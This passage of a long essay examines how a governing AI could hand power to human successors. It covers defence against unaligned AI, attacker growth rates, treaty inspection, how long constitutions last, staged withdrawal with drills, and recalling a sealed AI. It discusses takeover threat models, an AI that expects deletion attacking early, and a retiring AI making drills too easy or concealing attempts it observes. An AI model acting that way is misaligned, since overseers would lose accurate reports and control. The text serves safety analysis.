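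Byrnes also doubted that people would let their own AIs do what an effective defence required. The best way to stop a hidden AI might be to break into thousands of private computers, or to shut down a country's power supply on weak evidence. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* likewise argues that the owners of a defensive AI would be liable for what it did, so they could not let it break the law, even to fight an AI that was doing so. The successors can reduce this problem by passing emergency laws in advance and deciding who may invoke them, though this would give somebody the power to seize computers and cut off electricity at short notice.

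In the two MIRI papers of 2025, Scher, Barnett and their colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Barnett and Scher object to defensive acceleration because it has to succeed in every domain where an attacker could cause a catastrophe. If cyber defence, disease control, resistance to persuasion and physical defence each had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all four held would be only 66%. To bring the overall chance of failure down to 10%, each would need about a 97.4% chance of holding. Deterrence can't make up the difference, since some attackers don't care what happens to them afterwards.

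Scher and colleagues add that defence may come too late even where it eventually succeeds. AI systems may eventually be able to secure all critical computer systems, but other AI systems will probably be able to attack them before that work is finished. Entirely new kinds of technology may also appear, such as advanced nanotechnology or new methods of psychological manipulation. They think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophically dangerous and too hard to defend against.

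The argument that it is too late to defend against an unaligned AI once it has been built is weaker if a value-extrapolating AI has already governed for a long time. That AI could secure the world's computers before letting anyone else have an AI capable of attacking them, and it could investigate new technologies in private. The main danger would then be whatever it had failed to foresee or had chosen not to investigate.

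One undefended domain is also not always enough for a takeover. A cyberattack that shut down every power station would also shut down the attacker's computers unless the attacker had its own power supply. A disease that killed 90% of people would leave about 800 million who could keep fighting. An AI that still needed human workers to make chips and run power stations could not kill them without losing its supply of chips and power. But an AI would depend less on people in a highly automated world, which the retiring AI would probably leave behind. The successors could keep some of this protection by ensuring that the most important factories and power stations cannot run for long without people.

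Some unaligned AIs may also attack before they are strong enough to win. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* notes that an AI expecting people to delete it may prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat, and that others may misjudge their chances. The successors should investigate even a clumsy attack thoroughly, since it may be their only evidence of a project that inspectors missed.

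### What changes when the AI retires

A value-extrapolating AI in power can keep improving its defences as fast as any attacker improves. Once it has stepped down, the defenders may improve only at the speed of human institutions. They could still have far more resources than an attacker, but this advantage may not last.

Suppose an unaligned AI starts with a thousandth of the defenders' resources and doubles them every month, while the defenders double theirs every year. The AI has a tenth of the defenders' resources after about seven months and catches up after about 11. The time it takes to catch up, in months, is log₂(1,000) divided by the difference between the two growth rates, here 1 − 1/12 doublings a month. The table gives the results for AIs that grow more slowly and for one that starts with a millionth of the defenders' resources.

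| Attacker's resources double every | From a thousandth to a tenth | From a thousandth to parity | From a millionth to parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 7 months | 11 months | 22 months |
| 3 months | 27 months | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 6 months | 6.6 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Year | Never | Never | Never |

Making the attacker a thousand times smaller at the start only doubles the time it needs to reach parity. For the same reason, a counter-attack has to be complete. If the defenders destroy 99.9% of an AI that has reached parity, it can be back at parity 11 months later.

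If the attacker's resources doubled every month for 11 months, they would grow by a factor of slightly more than 2,000. An AI might manage this for a while by breaking into computers or earning money online, but it could hardly build factories and power stations that fast unnoticed. Limits on hardware also help with defence, because an attacker cannot steal chips that don't exist or keep using chips that stop working without a licence. If these limits hold, the first row of the table is too pessimistic except when the attacker is still small.

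The defenders' resources also help only if they are used for defence. If the successors spend 1% of their resources on defence, an attacker with 0.1% of the total has a tenth as much as the defence budget. At the rates in the first row, it would overtake that budget in under four months. Governments can spend much more in an emergency, as they do in wartime, if they learn of the attack early. The successors should decide in advance which data centres and factories would switch to defence, and practise the switch.

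Defences that the AI leaves behind face a similar problem. Suppose it leaves a shield, and defeating that shield takes 1,000 times the ability of any attacker in the world at the time. If attackers' abilities double every year, the shield lasts about ten years. A shield that takes a million times their ability to defeat lasts about twenty. Attackers may also be able to practise on a copy of the shield in private, while the defenders learn of a weakness only when somebody exploits it.

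Some defences don't wear out in this way because they leave nothing to exploit. If a lock's software has no flaws, a more intelligent attacker can't find one, although it may find another way into the building. Clean air protects people against viruses that nobody has designed yet. The retiring AI should prefer defences like these to ones that rely on outsmarting the attacker. Some tasks, such as recognising a new kind of deception, do require outsmarting it, and for these the successors will need people and supervised AI systems that can keep improving the defence. That work could also produce better methods of attack.

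### The dilemma of perfect defence

If such defences became good enough, they would also protect the hell polises described earlier, and nobody could stop the rulers from torturing their victims. Yudkowsky regarded this as morally even worse than a world where attack beats defence and one aggressor can eventually take everything. The usual alternative is a singleton that prevents both outcomes.

Intermediate cases are possible. Suppose breaking into a community takes ten times its resources, and there are 100 communities of equal size. No community could conquer its neighbour alone, but ten acting together could rescue the victims of an eleventh. This would work only while the communities stayed roughly equal, because one that grew tenfold could start conquering the others.

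Communities that wanted to remain open to rescue might also have to give up some of the peace and cheap security that strong defences would bring. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* analyses a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because small forces are then enough to keep the peace. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they need large forces to deter each other and any wars are large.

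Communities could instead agree to admit inspectors before their defenses become impregnable. But if a community later expelled the inspectors, nobody could force their way in. To prevent this, the others would need a way in that the community could not close, and an unaligned AI might find it too.

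## Committing the successors to keep the safeguards

A community that admits inspectors today can expel them later, and most other safeguards also depend on people continuing to cooperate. Nearly everyone may sincerely agree to register chips, restrict research and pay for defences on the day the AI retires, but the plan works only if that agreement holds for centuries.

Interests will change in that time. A region without chip factories loses little by accepting a cap on production, but fifty years later it may want to build some. There will also be new people who never agreed to anything. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that every constitution should expire after nineteen years, because he estimated that most of the adults alive when it began would be dead by then. Digital minds could make this turnover much faster. If a population doubled every year by creating new minds, only about one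 in a thousand would have been present at an agreement made ten years earlier. Copies of the signers might remember signing, but newly designed minds would not.

If the safeguards work, people will also gradually forget the danger. Even someone who remembers it may gain by cheating, as long as everyone else complies.

### What a state gains by defecting

Suppose two states, A and B, have agreed not to build powerful AI. If both comply, A values the outcome at 10. If A secretly builds an AI while B complies, A expects 15 because it thinks the AI will obey, and B gets 2. If both build one, they race each other and each expects 4. The table shows A's expected result, first without inspection and then with it.

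| A's choice | No inspection, B complies | No inspection, B defects | Inspection, B complies | Inspection, B defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 10 | 2 | 10 | 8.4 |
| Defect | 15 | 4 | 7 | 5.3 |

Without inspection, A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and each gets 4, although each would have gotten 10 if neither had defected.

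In the last two columns, inspectors have an 80% chance of finding each secret project in time to stop it, and any state they catch incurs a penalty of 5. A now does better by complying whatever B does. In general, if a state would gain G by defecting alone and the penalty is F, complying is the better choice when the chance of detection is above G/(G + F). Here G is 5, so the chance must be above 50% with a penalty of 5, but only above 25% with a penalty of 15. With no penalty, even a 99% chance of detection would not deter A, because getting caught would only return it to where it started.

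Trading partners often keep their bargains without formal penalties because they expect to deal with each other again. If A and B played this game repeatedly, and each stopped cooperating for good after a single defection, each would do better by complying as long as it valued the next round at least 45% as much as the present one. But the threat of losing future cooperation would not deter a state that expects its AI to win it control of the world, because that state does not expect a next round.

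The figure of 15 also depends on what A believes about AI. If A counts an unaligned AI as −100, defecting alone stops being attractive, even without inspection, once A puts the chance of its own AI turning out unaligned above about 4%. A state that judges the danger realistically may therefore not want to cheat, but one that has forgotten the danger or has overconfident engineers still will.

The enforcers have a similar problem. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) describes citizens whose leader breaks the constitution. They do best if they all resist together, but anyone who resists alone suffers for nothing, so each is tempted to keep quiet. A written rule defines what counts as a violation, so people can expect others to recognise one and join in resisting. A ban on training runs above a stated number of operations should therefore be easier to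 enforce than a ban on "dangerous AI", even if the number is somewhat arbitrary.

### How long constitutions last

One way to bind later generations is to write the safeguards into a constitution. Elkins and colleagues traced the constitutions of every independent state except the United Kingdom from 1789 to 2006. Of 792 new constitutional systems, 518 had been replaced, 82 had been suspended, and 192 were still in force. They estimated that half of all constitutions end by age 18 and that 19% last to age 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives a median lifespan of 19 years, which people often misquote as the average.

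Constitutions last much longer in some regions. Jones (2025), in *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?*, found a mean lifespan of 43 years in Western Europe and North America, 52 in Oceania and 15 in Latin America and the Caribbean. The first figure is about three years higher because Jones dates the British constitution from 1689. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had reached the age of 100, though many of the others had been adopted less than a century earlier.

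A world constitution might last longer than national ones. Elkins and colleagues found that defeat in war raised a constitution's risk of replacement by about half, and a world authority has no foreign enemy to lose to. But a coup more than doubled the risk, and a coup could still happen under a world authority.

New constitutions keep many of the old rules. But a society that replaced its constitution every 19 years would adopt about 53 in a thousand years. Even if each replacement had only a 1% chance of dropping the ban on unaligned AI, the chance of losing the ban in that time would be about 41%.

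A rule also doesn't always last as long as the constitution that contains it. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have prevented President Getúlio Vargas from being re-elected in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia instead kept their constitutions but had them amended so that they could run again. The United States has had the same constitution since 1789, but its constitutional ban on alcohol lasted less than fourteen years.

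These cases matter because the best-known advice for making a constitution last is to make it easy to change. Elkins and colleagues estimate that an easily amended constitution has a 70% chance of reaching the age of 50, against 13% for one that is hard to amend. A leader who can amend the rules has less reason to scrap them. The political scientist George Tsebelis notes that other recent studies found no effect of amendment rules, and he attributes the disagreement to poorly chosen variables and methods, so the exact percentages may be unreliable. Even if they are right, they concern the survival of a whole constitution, but the planners mainly want to preserve one part of it.

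The opposite approach is an eternity clause, which forbids amending certain provisions. According to *Eternity clause*, 59 of the 193 written constitutions in force have one. ConstitutionNet's *Limitations to constitutional amendments* warns that even a united parliament with strong public support may be unable to change such a provision. People who badly want to change it must then break the constitution, and may lose the rest of it too.

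It would be better to separate the ban from its technical details. The ban could be very hard to repeal, while ordinary laws set the limits on chips and training runs. Those laws should be easier to tighten than to loosen, because a fixed limit would become useless as algorithms improved.

The AI should also let people write the constitution themselves. Elkins and colleagues found that approval by referendum or an elected convention made constitutions last longer in democracies, though not in dictatorships. Perhaps the nearest precedent for a constitution dictated by a departing AI is one written under foreign occupation. Elkins and colleagues expected such constitutions to be fragile but found that occupation had no clear effect.

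### Treaties and abandoned technologies

If several states succeed the AI, a treaty with mutual inspection can provide the detection and penalties that a national constitution lacks. But states can leave treaties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003, less than four years before its first nuclear test. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, because they feared Russia. Frightened states are the most likely to abandon a commitment and will also be the most tempted to build AI. An AI treaty should therefore require a notice period much longer than a prohibited project would take, with inspections continuing throughout.

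Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, reviews many attempts to ban or restrict technologies. Some of his cases are in the table.

| Technology | Restriction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong encryption | American export controls in the 1990s | Failed, because anyone could copy the code |
| Recreational drugs | Decades of prohibition in most of the world | Use is still widespread, but scientific research fell sharply |
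| Embryonic stem cells | Limits on American federal funding from 1996 | Private investors and individual states paid instead |
| Human reproductive cloning | Bans in most countries | Successful, mainly because few people want it |
| Blinding laser weapons | A treaty of 1995, before any army had used them in battle | Largely successful, though weapons that dazzle may partly get round it |
| Chemical weapons | A treaty with an inspection body | Some states have still used them, but they could be far more common |

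Sandberg concludes that bans tend to work when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, few people want the technology, and a single body makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people have strong incentives to develop the technology, can do so cheaply in small, hidden places, and many parties are involved. None of the bans he examined was completely effective.

Almost nobody wants an unaligned AI, but many people will want a powerful one, so incentives work against a ban. Hardware requirements make a ban easier to enforce only while a dangerous AI needs thousands of chips. Sandberg also discusses Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important ability that technology can provide. If that is true, a ban can only delay a dangerous AI that is technically possible, and its main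 value is giving people time to prepare defences.

South Africa is the most encouraging case. It secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and given up all of them. But it gave them up as the Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving Angola, when it no longer had much use for them. It also didn't admit to having had them until 1993. Other countries could check its account afterwards, but they hadn't been able to stop it from building the bombs. Ukraine's experience is a warning to anyone who asks states to disarm. It gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for security assurances from Russia and others, and Russia later invaded it.

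One person can break a widely shared rule, as the Chinese scientist He Jiankui did when he edited the genes of human embryos. In November 2018 he announced that twin girls had been born from them. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. That may have discouraged others, but the girls had already been born. Punishing someone after they had built an unaligned AI would probably be too late to matter, and there might be nobody left to do it.

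### Education and shared values

Education changes the incentives directly, because people who understand the danger have less reason to want a prohibited AI. It probably works best on professional researchers. Sandberg observes that researchers usually work openly, obey the law and want funding and prestige, so bans affect them more than they affect criminals. He also thinks a strong taboo has helped to limit the spread of biological weapons, even though the treaty banning them has no enforcement body. But the taboo did not stop the secret Soviet biological weapons programme.

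Bostrom's doubt about changing people's motives applies here too. If ten million people could build a dangerous AI and education convinced 99.99% of them not to, a thousand would remain unconvinced. Education is much more useful when a project needs hundreds of staff, since any of them may refuse to take part.

Each generation also has to learn the lesson again. At Ise in Japan, carpenters have rebuilt a wooden shrine about every twenty years since the seventh century, so the young can learn from the old. The successors could likewise have every generation renegotiate the safeguards and practise using them, instead of just reading about them. But civil war interrupted the rebuilding at Ise for more than a century, and people might not survive a gap that long in the safeguards against AI.

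### AI systems that hold people to the agreement

Human institutions forget their purpose partly because their members die and their new members want different things. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI could remove both causes. They claim that once AI can do everything a person can, people could build an institution that would pursue almost any chosen goal for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. One of their examples is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

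The institution would need a detailed record of its goals. Written laws record too little, because when a situation arises that the lawmakers never imagined, nobody can ask them about it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds, either uploaded people or AIs that have discussed many difficult cases with the founders. When a new question arose, the institution could start up a stored mind and ask it.

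Digital records can last because computers can correct the errors in them. Suppose each copy of a record has an independent 1% chance of being wrong at a given point. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 0.03%, and with nine it is about one in 80 million. The institution could also keep copies on every continent and, later, on other planets, so that no local disaster would destroy them all.

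The AIs that carry out the institution's work are harder to keep stable than its records, since they have to learn about the world and learning might change their values. Finnveden and colleagues propose several precautions:

- The institution regularly resets its AIs to a version that it has tested thoroughly.
- Several copies of an AI hear the evidence on an important question in different orders, discuss it and vote.
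- AIs that have learned less supervise those that have learned more, and can veto anything dangerous.
- If an argument keeps changing the AIs' values, the institution stops them from considering it.

Finally, the institution has to be strong enough that nobody can overthrow it. Finnveden and colleagues assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create and arm it. It could then make enough loyal AIs to watch everyone, though it might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or leaving for space without permission.

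They are more confident about storing the goals and defending the institution than about keeping its AIs loyal, and they think there is at least a 20% chance that a society could be kept stable for a trillion years. They also assume that people can align AI of roughly human ability, which should be much easier after a value-extrapolating AI has governed. The proposal's weakness for this purpose is political, because an institution with an unbeatable army of AIs is a singleton, and people who put themselves under one would have gained little self-rule from the old AI's retirement.

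A narrow AI could do part of the job with far less power. It could store the text of the ban, report anybody who tried to evade it and refuse licences for prohibited training runs. It would not take bribes or get bored, and error correction would protect its records just as well. But the claim about millions of years would no longer apply, because this AI could not defend itself against a government that wanted to switch it off. It would mainly help by making any breach of the agreement obvious to everyone at once, which would make it easier for other states to act together.

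As with Goertzel's Nanny, the words in a narrow AI's rules, such as "chip" or "training", may no longer describe the technology they were meant to cover, and somebody then has to reinterpret the ban. The successors could consult a stored mind and leave the decision to a human court. They should first find out whether the stored mind is conscious, since repeatedly waking and resetting a person could be very cruel.

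### Successors who change their own values

People change their minds as they age, under social pressure and when they hear new arguments. Ending ageing would not by itself keep the same leaders in charge. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

Uploaded successors could also edit their values directly. Someone might remove a fear of AI because it was unpleasant, or increase their curiosity and then find the ban on research unbearable. If such changes were random, they would mostly cancel out in a vote, but one persuasive argument could change everybody's values in the same direction.

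Competition can erode the safeguards even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose one community keeps safeguards that slow its growth to 2% a year, while another abandons them and grows by 3%. If they start at equal size, the second will be about 130 times as large as the first after 500 years, and most people will belong to a community without safeguards. To prevent this, the agreement has to make every community bear a similar share of the burden, or let those that keep the safeguards restrain the others before falling far behind.

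If the successors compared themselves with stored copies of their earlier selves, they would find many changes in their values, but they could not tell from the comparison which changes were mistakes, since earlier selves may reject real progress. The successors should therefore be free to change most of their values, and the agreement should cover what they build instead of what they think. Finnveden and colleagues suggest something similar, an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection.

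### Settlements that enforcement cannot reach in time

Settlements on Mars would be close enough to inspect. Signals take between 3 and 22 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, so monitors on Earth could still notice a suspicious project quickly. Sending a team might take months, so people on Mars would have to do most of the enforcement themselves.

This does not work between stars. The nearest star to the Sun is 4.2 light years away. If settlers there began a six-month project to build an AI, Earth would learn of it 3.7 years after they had finished. A ship that left Earth when the news arrived and travelled at a tenth of the speed of light would reach them 46 years after the project began.

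Distance would give Earth some protection, but only against slow attackers. An AI that left that star at a tenth of the speed of light would arrive about 38 years after news of its departure, while one travelling at 99% of the speed of light would arrive about 15 days after the news.

The safeguards therefore have to travel with the settlers. Finnveden and colleagues think this would work for their institution, because each expedition could carry a perfect copy of it, with rules agreed in advance for resolving any differences between copies. Settlers with only a treaty and a narrow AI could dismantle the safeguards on the way, and nobody at home would know for years. The first departures may also be irreversible. Finnveden and colleagues say that if independent groups left in many directions, humanity might never again be able to coordinate as a whole. A cautious AI would prevent interstellar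 settlement until it had worked out how to protect the settlements from one another, and would not retire before then unless its successors could enforce the same delay.

### Permanence and the freedom to correct mistakes

An unbreakable commitment would also prevent anyone from correcting its mistakes. Yudkowsky faced this problem when a correspondent worried that a majority of humanity's extrapolated wishes might override somebody's basic rights. He guessed in reply that CEV's successor might have a permanent Bill of Rights, because humanity might rather limit its descendants' freedom than allow the worst outcomes.

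Yudkowsky refused to write these rights into the initial dynamic. He said that if he listed ten, "I would get at least three Wrong". He also thought it would amount to taking over the world, because the programmers would be deciding humanity's future in humanity's place. An AI can learn that a right is inalienable only from people who believe it is, and those people may be a minority. Yudkowsky asked his correspondent whether he would want to be subject to a small minority's idea of an inalienable right if he didn't share it. He expected the majority to complain afterwards that nobody should have put such rights to a vote, but he still preferred to leave the decision to a wiser system.

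An AI that is about to retire may be that wiser system, so his modesty doesn't rule out a permanent ban on unaligned AI. There is also more reason to make this ban permanent than most rights, because people who wrongly repeal it may not live to restore it. But the ban could be badly worded. For example, it might classify every new mind that disagrees with its founders as unaligned, and so outlaw a whole class of innocent people. If each entrenched rule has a 30% chance of containing a serious mistake, as Yudkowsky guesses, the chance that all ten are sound is only about 3%, so the successors should entrench as few rules as possible.

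They should also leave a slow way to repeal even those. Norway's constitution, which Ginsburg and Melton praise for being easy to change, makes every proposed amendment wait until after the next election. A ban on unaligned AI could require several votes, each a generation apart. Suppose there is a 20% chance in any generation that a majority wants to repeal the ban for some passing reason. If a vote is held every 25 years and one is enough for repeal, the ban will almost certainly be repealed within a thousand years. If repeal takes three successive votes, the chance is about 22%, and if it takes five, just under 1%.

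With five votes, however, correcting a mistake would take at least a century. Moods can also last longer than a generation, so the risk of repeal would be higher than these figures. The successors could begin with a shorter process and lengthen it as they gained confidence in the wording. In urgent cases, several independent bodies could exempt a named project under close inspection. The exemption would end on a fixed date unless all of the bodies renewed it.

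## Withdrawing in stages and testing whether the safeguards hold

The successors cannot undo a full retirement that came too early, although they can amend a badly worded ban. The planners should therefore withdraw the AI's help in stages and leave the irreversible step until the safeguards have worked without that help.

### The order of work

| Stage | Test for moving on | Signs of failure | Way back |
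|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The successors run the safeguards and the AI supervises | They stop every planted project in a full series of drills without its help | The AI has to step in, or people wait for its advice | The AI takes over the weak safeguard |
| 2. The AI only observes, unless a catastrophe is imminent | They pass a new series, and the AI knows of no real attempt that they missed | The AI reports a missed attempt | Return to stage 1 |
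| 3. The AI is sealed, but people can wake it | They pass again under staff who never worked with the AI | Missed drills, shrinking budgets or lost key shares | Wake the AI for a fixed term |
| 4. People destroy the last copy | A final yes from an independent judge | Any failure now comes too late | None |

The AI first stops doing the work, then stops helping, then stops watching, and finally loses the ability to return. If all this happened on one day, it would be hard to tell which step had caused a later failure.

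The observer stage is worth keeping because it shows how many attempts to build unaligned AI the inspectors miss, which people can hardly learn any other way. Inspectors can count only the attempts they catch, but an AI that still sees everything can count them all. It should stay silent about each attempt until shortly before the last safe moment to stop it, so that the inspectors have a fair chance to find it. Suppose that after twenty years it reports ten attempts, of which the inspectors found six. Until then, the inspectors may have thought they had caught every attempt. The count depends on the AI's honesty, because people can ask for evidence of each attempt it reports but cannot check for attempts it has concealed.

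Some earlier decisions are also irreversible. Nobody can take back a published method, and it would be very hard to recall fast chips from millions of homes. Scrapping the only machines able to run the AI would turn stage 3 into stage 4. The planners should leave all of these decisions until last. They should also announce the tests rather than a retirement date, because a patient builder would wait for the date.

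Nuclear operators also start up a new reactor in stages. They load the fuel, begin a chain reaction at very low power and raise the power in steps. In Britain the regulator can set hold points that the operator may not pass without its consent. The operator must also have a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the plant is safe, and review it about every ten years. Tests can also be dangerous. In April 1986 the operators at Chernobyl were running a safety test, with the emergency cooling system disabled, when the reactor exploded. Any test that switches off a safeguard should be done in stage 1, while the AI can still take that safeguard's place.

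### Why a quiet period proves little

While the AI is present, people who might build a dangerous AI expect to be caught. Suppose there would be an average of one attempt every two years without the AI, and its presence deters 95% of them. There would then be one attempt every 40 years on average, and about a 47% chance of none in 30 years. After the AI left, attempts would become twenty times as common. A sealed AI also deters people, so even a stage 3 without attempts is weak evidence about stage 4.

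Even if the AI deterred nobody, a period without a new unaligned AI would be weak evidence that the safeguards hold. If the hazard rate is constant, people would need about 3/h years without one to be 95% confident that the rate is below a limit h, because the chance of a quiet period of T years at that limit is e^(−hT), which falls to 5% when hT is about 3. Confirming a limit of 0.1% a year would therefore take about 3,000 years, and 0.001% would take about 300,000.

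A shorter quiet period should change people's minds only slightly. Suppose they think the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.001%. Thirty quiet years have a 74% chance of happening if the risk is 1% and are almost certain if it is 0.001%, so the probability that the risk is 1% falls only from 50% to 43%.

A quiet period is better evidence that the safeguards work if people were actively looking for violations. Before the World Health Organization certified that smallpox was gone, countries where it had recently spread had to go at least two years without a case while health workers searched for one. The organisation also offered a reward for reporting a case. The successors should likewise discount any quiet year in which inspectors neither made surprise visits nor followed up tips.

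### What drills can show

In a drill, a team pretends to run a covert project and the inspectors try to find it. If they would detect only 95% of such projects, the chance of detecting 59 out of 59 would be 0.95^59, or 4.8%. A perfect series of 59 therefore supports a detection rate above 95% with 95% confidence. If each drill takes six months and ten run at once, the series takes three years instead of thousands. A longer series with one miss in 93 drills, or two in 124, gives the same assurance.

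Nuclear engineers use the same arithmetic for computer models of accidents. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) found that 59 runs can be enough, but that the method tends to overestimate how bad the results could be, by 40.6% in one test. Drills are also conservative, since inspectors who detect 98% of projects have only about a 30% chance of detecting all 59 in a series.

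Good inspectors will therefore often fail, and people will want to let them try again. *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* (Pal and Makai, 2004) warns that repeating such an analysis has a considerable chance of giving a worse value than the first. Anyone who can repeat a series and report only the best result can exploit this variation. Inspectors with a detection rate of exactly 95% would have about a 39% chance of at least one perfect series in ten attempts. If the planners allow three attempts, each series should have 80 drills, and inspectors should pass only if they complete at least one series without a miss. This keeps the chance of wrongly passing such inspectors below 5%.

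These figures assume that the drills are independent. If 59 drills are of only five kinds, and inspectors who catch one drill of a kind always catch the others, the drills amount to five trials and support a detection rate of only 55%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied the same problem in safety-critical software. A self-driving car, for example, may make several mistakes in a row when driving conditions suddenly change. They found that an assessor who begins with too little confidence in a system can end up with even less after a long run of successes.

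*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes how an unreliable system whose failures come in bunches can produce a long run without failures. The longer the run, the more it may point to bunched failures rather than ordinary reliability. In some of Salako and Zhao's scenarios, a few failures would have been more reassuring than none. So the successors need good reasons to trust a safeguard's design before they start testing it, and they should vary the sites, methods and teams as much as they can.

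Drills should also be harder than most real attempts. *Operational Guidelines for Use of Radiation Portal Monitors in Nuclear Facilities*, which covers detectors that scan people and vehicles for radioactive material, recommends testing under the most challenging conditions instead of the most likely ones. Its tests also check for false alarms and whether the system reports a fault when a tester disconnects a sensor. The successors could secretly disconnect a power meter at a data centre and time how long somebody takes to notice.

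The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft guide *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023) says that an intruder who can work out where a sensor's detection zone ends may be able to defeat the sensor. Some drill teams should therefore know exactly which activities trigger an alarm. The guide also divides physical protection into detection, delay and response, so a drill should continue until someone has reached the site and stopped the work.

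During the first two stages, the AI could design the drills, since it would be the most capable attacker available. But an AI that wanted to leave could make them too easy, so independent teams should design at least half of them. The people monitoring the safeguards must also be able to tell a drill from an emergency. In November 1979, screens at American warning centres briefly showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system.

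Even a perfect series leaves a lot of uncertainty about the future. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the lowest probability of future failure-free operation that is consistent with what an assessor can justify. By a simpler calculation, someone who at first considers every detection rate equally likely, and then sees 59 successes, should give only about a 50% chance that the next 59 projects will all be detected.

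Drills cannot show directly that a plan meets a strict limit. If there is one attempt every two years, a yearly risk limit of 0.001% allows only one attempt in 50,000 to succeed, and it would take about 150,000 drills without a failure to support that. Planners can use drills to reject bad safeguards, but most of the case for a very low risk has to come from features of the design, such as hardware too scarce for an attempt or defences that fail for unrelated reasons.

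### Waking a sealed AI

Recalling the AI, like keeping custody of its weights, should require several independent bodies. None of them should run a safeguard, because officials whose inspectors have just missed a project may want to hide the mistake. The conditions for recall should be written down before the AI is shut down. A reasonable rule would allow recall only if an unaligned AI is operating or about to operate, and the successors cannot stop it themselves.

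Speed matters because some attackers could grow very quickly. An unaligned AI that doubled its resources every month would have 64 times as many after a six-month debate. The key holders should practise every step except waking the AI, and use a harmless model to check that the machines still work.

If recall is too easy, a false alarm could trigger it. NRC's *Intrusion Alarm Assessment* tells nuclear operators to assess whether each alarm is genuine, because weather and other conditions can set off the sensors. Suppose a genuine emergency happens once in 400 years on average, but a false alarm convincing enough to trigger a recall happens once in ten. There would be 40 mistaken recalls for every justified one. If each recall had a 1% chance of ending in disaster, the mistaken ones would add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk, twice the 0.05 points that a sealed copy removed in the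 earlier example. A second check, using separate sensors and staff, could cut the added risk to 0.005 percentage points by rejecting 95% of the false alarms.

A recall could end in disaster because the key holders have to decrypt the weights and run them. A thief who cannot capture five of the seven key shares might fake an emergency, wait for the holders to bring their shares together, and copy the AI from a machine he has already tampered with. He could then change its goals. The AI should start in isolation, examine the evidence for itself, and shut down again if the emergency is false or somebody has coerced the holders. This protects against a false alarm but doesn't stop a thief who has already copied the AI.

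Smallpox is again a warning. The last natural case was in 1977, but the next year a medical photographer in Birmingham died after catching the disease in a building where a laboratory kept the virus. Two laboratories still hold stocks, and governments have repeatedly postponed a decision to destroy them.

After several decades the AI may also be out of date. Its chips may have failed. It will know nothing about attackers who have developed since it went dormant, and though it can study them, it may not learn fast enough. The wishes it acted on may have changed, and it will never have consulted the people born or digital minds created since. The recall rules can also become outdated. The NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* found the commission's own guide to perimeter alarms "technically out of date", partly because new technologies needed different tests. The successors should review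 the rules every few years and stop counting on recall if the AI could no longer defeat a modern attacker.

If the AI is recalled, something must also make it withdraw again. Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency ends after 21 days unless parliament extends it, by a simple majority the first time and by 60% after that. A similar rule would make each extension of the AI's return harder to obtain. But deadlines often fail to end emergency powers. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and American presidents were still renewing it more than forty years later. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 gave several surveillance powers an expiry date, and Congress made most of them permanent in 2006. An expiry date still suits a recall much better than the original withdrawal, where it would have the same drawback as the AI Nanny's timed handover.

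An AI that can be recalled has not stepped down if it monitors the world and can wake itself, because it still holds power. If only people can wake it, power has passed to whoever controls the recall, and the AI has stepped down in the sense that matters for self-rule. However, its successors may neglect their own safeguards if they expect to be rescued, so a drill that they can pass only by recalling the AI should count as a failure.

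### The Last Judge

Somebody outside the project should decide whether the irreversible step may go ahead. Before the launch of a CEV system, Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. He wrote that the programmers may switch the system off but may not steer it.

The judge can still steer the outcome by repeatedly refusing plans. Choosing among three plans gives the judge log₂(3), or about 1.6, bits of influence, and choosing among sixteen gives four bits. Yudkowsky would have allowed at least three tries but considered anyone who needed many more incompetent. The planners could set the same limit and, if the judge refuses three retirement plans, rethink their whole approach before submitting a fourth.

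In Yudkowsky's proposal, a refusal means the AI never runs. *SIAI CV critique*, an early response to CEV, asks what would then prevent others from creating superintelligent minds by different methods. In a staged withdrawal, a refusal keeps an existing AI available. Refusing wrongly is usually the safer mistake, because people can try again. If the judge refuses because the AI itself seems flawed, a separate body should be able to shut it down, even though the successors would then have to rely on unfinished safeguards.

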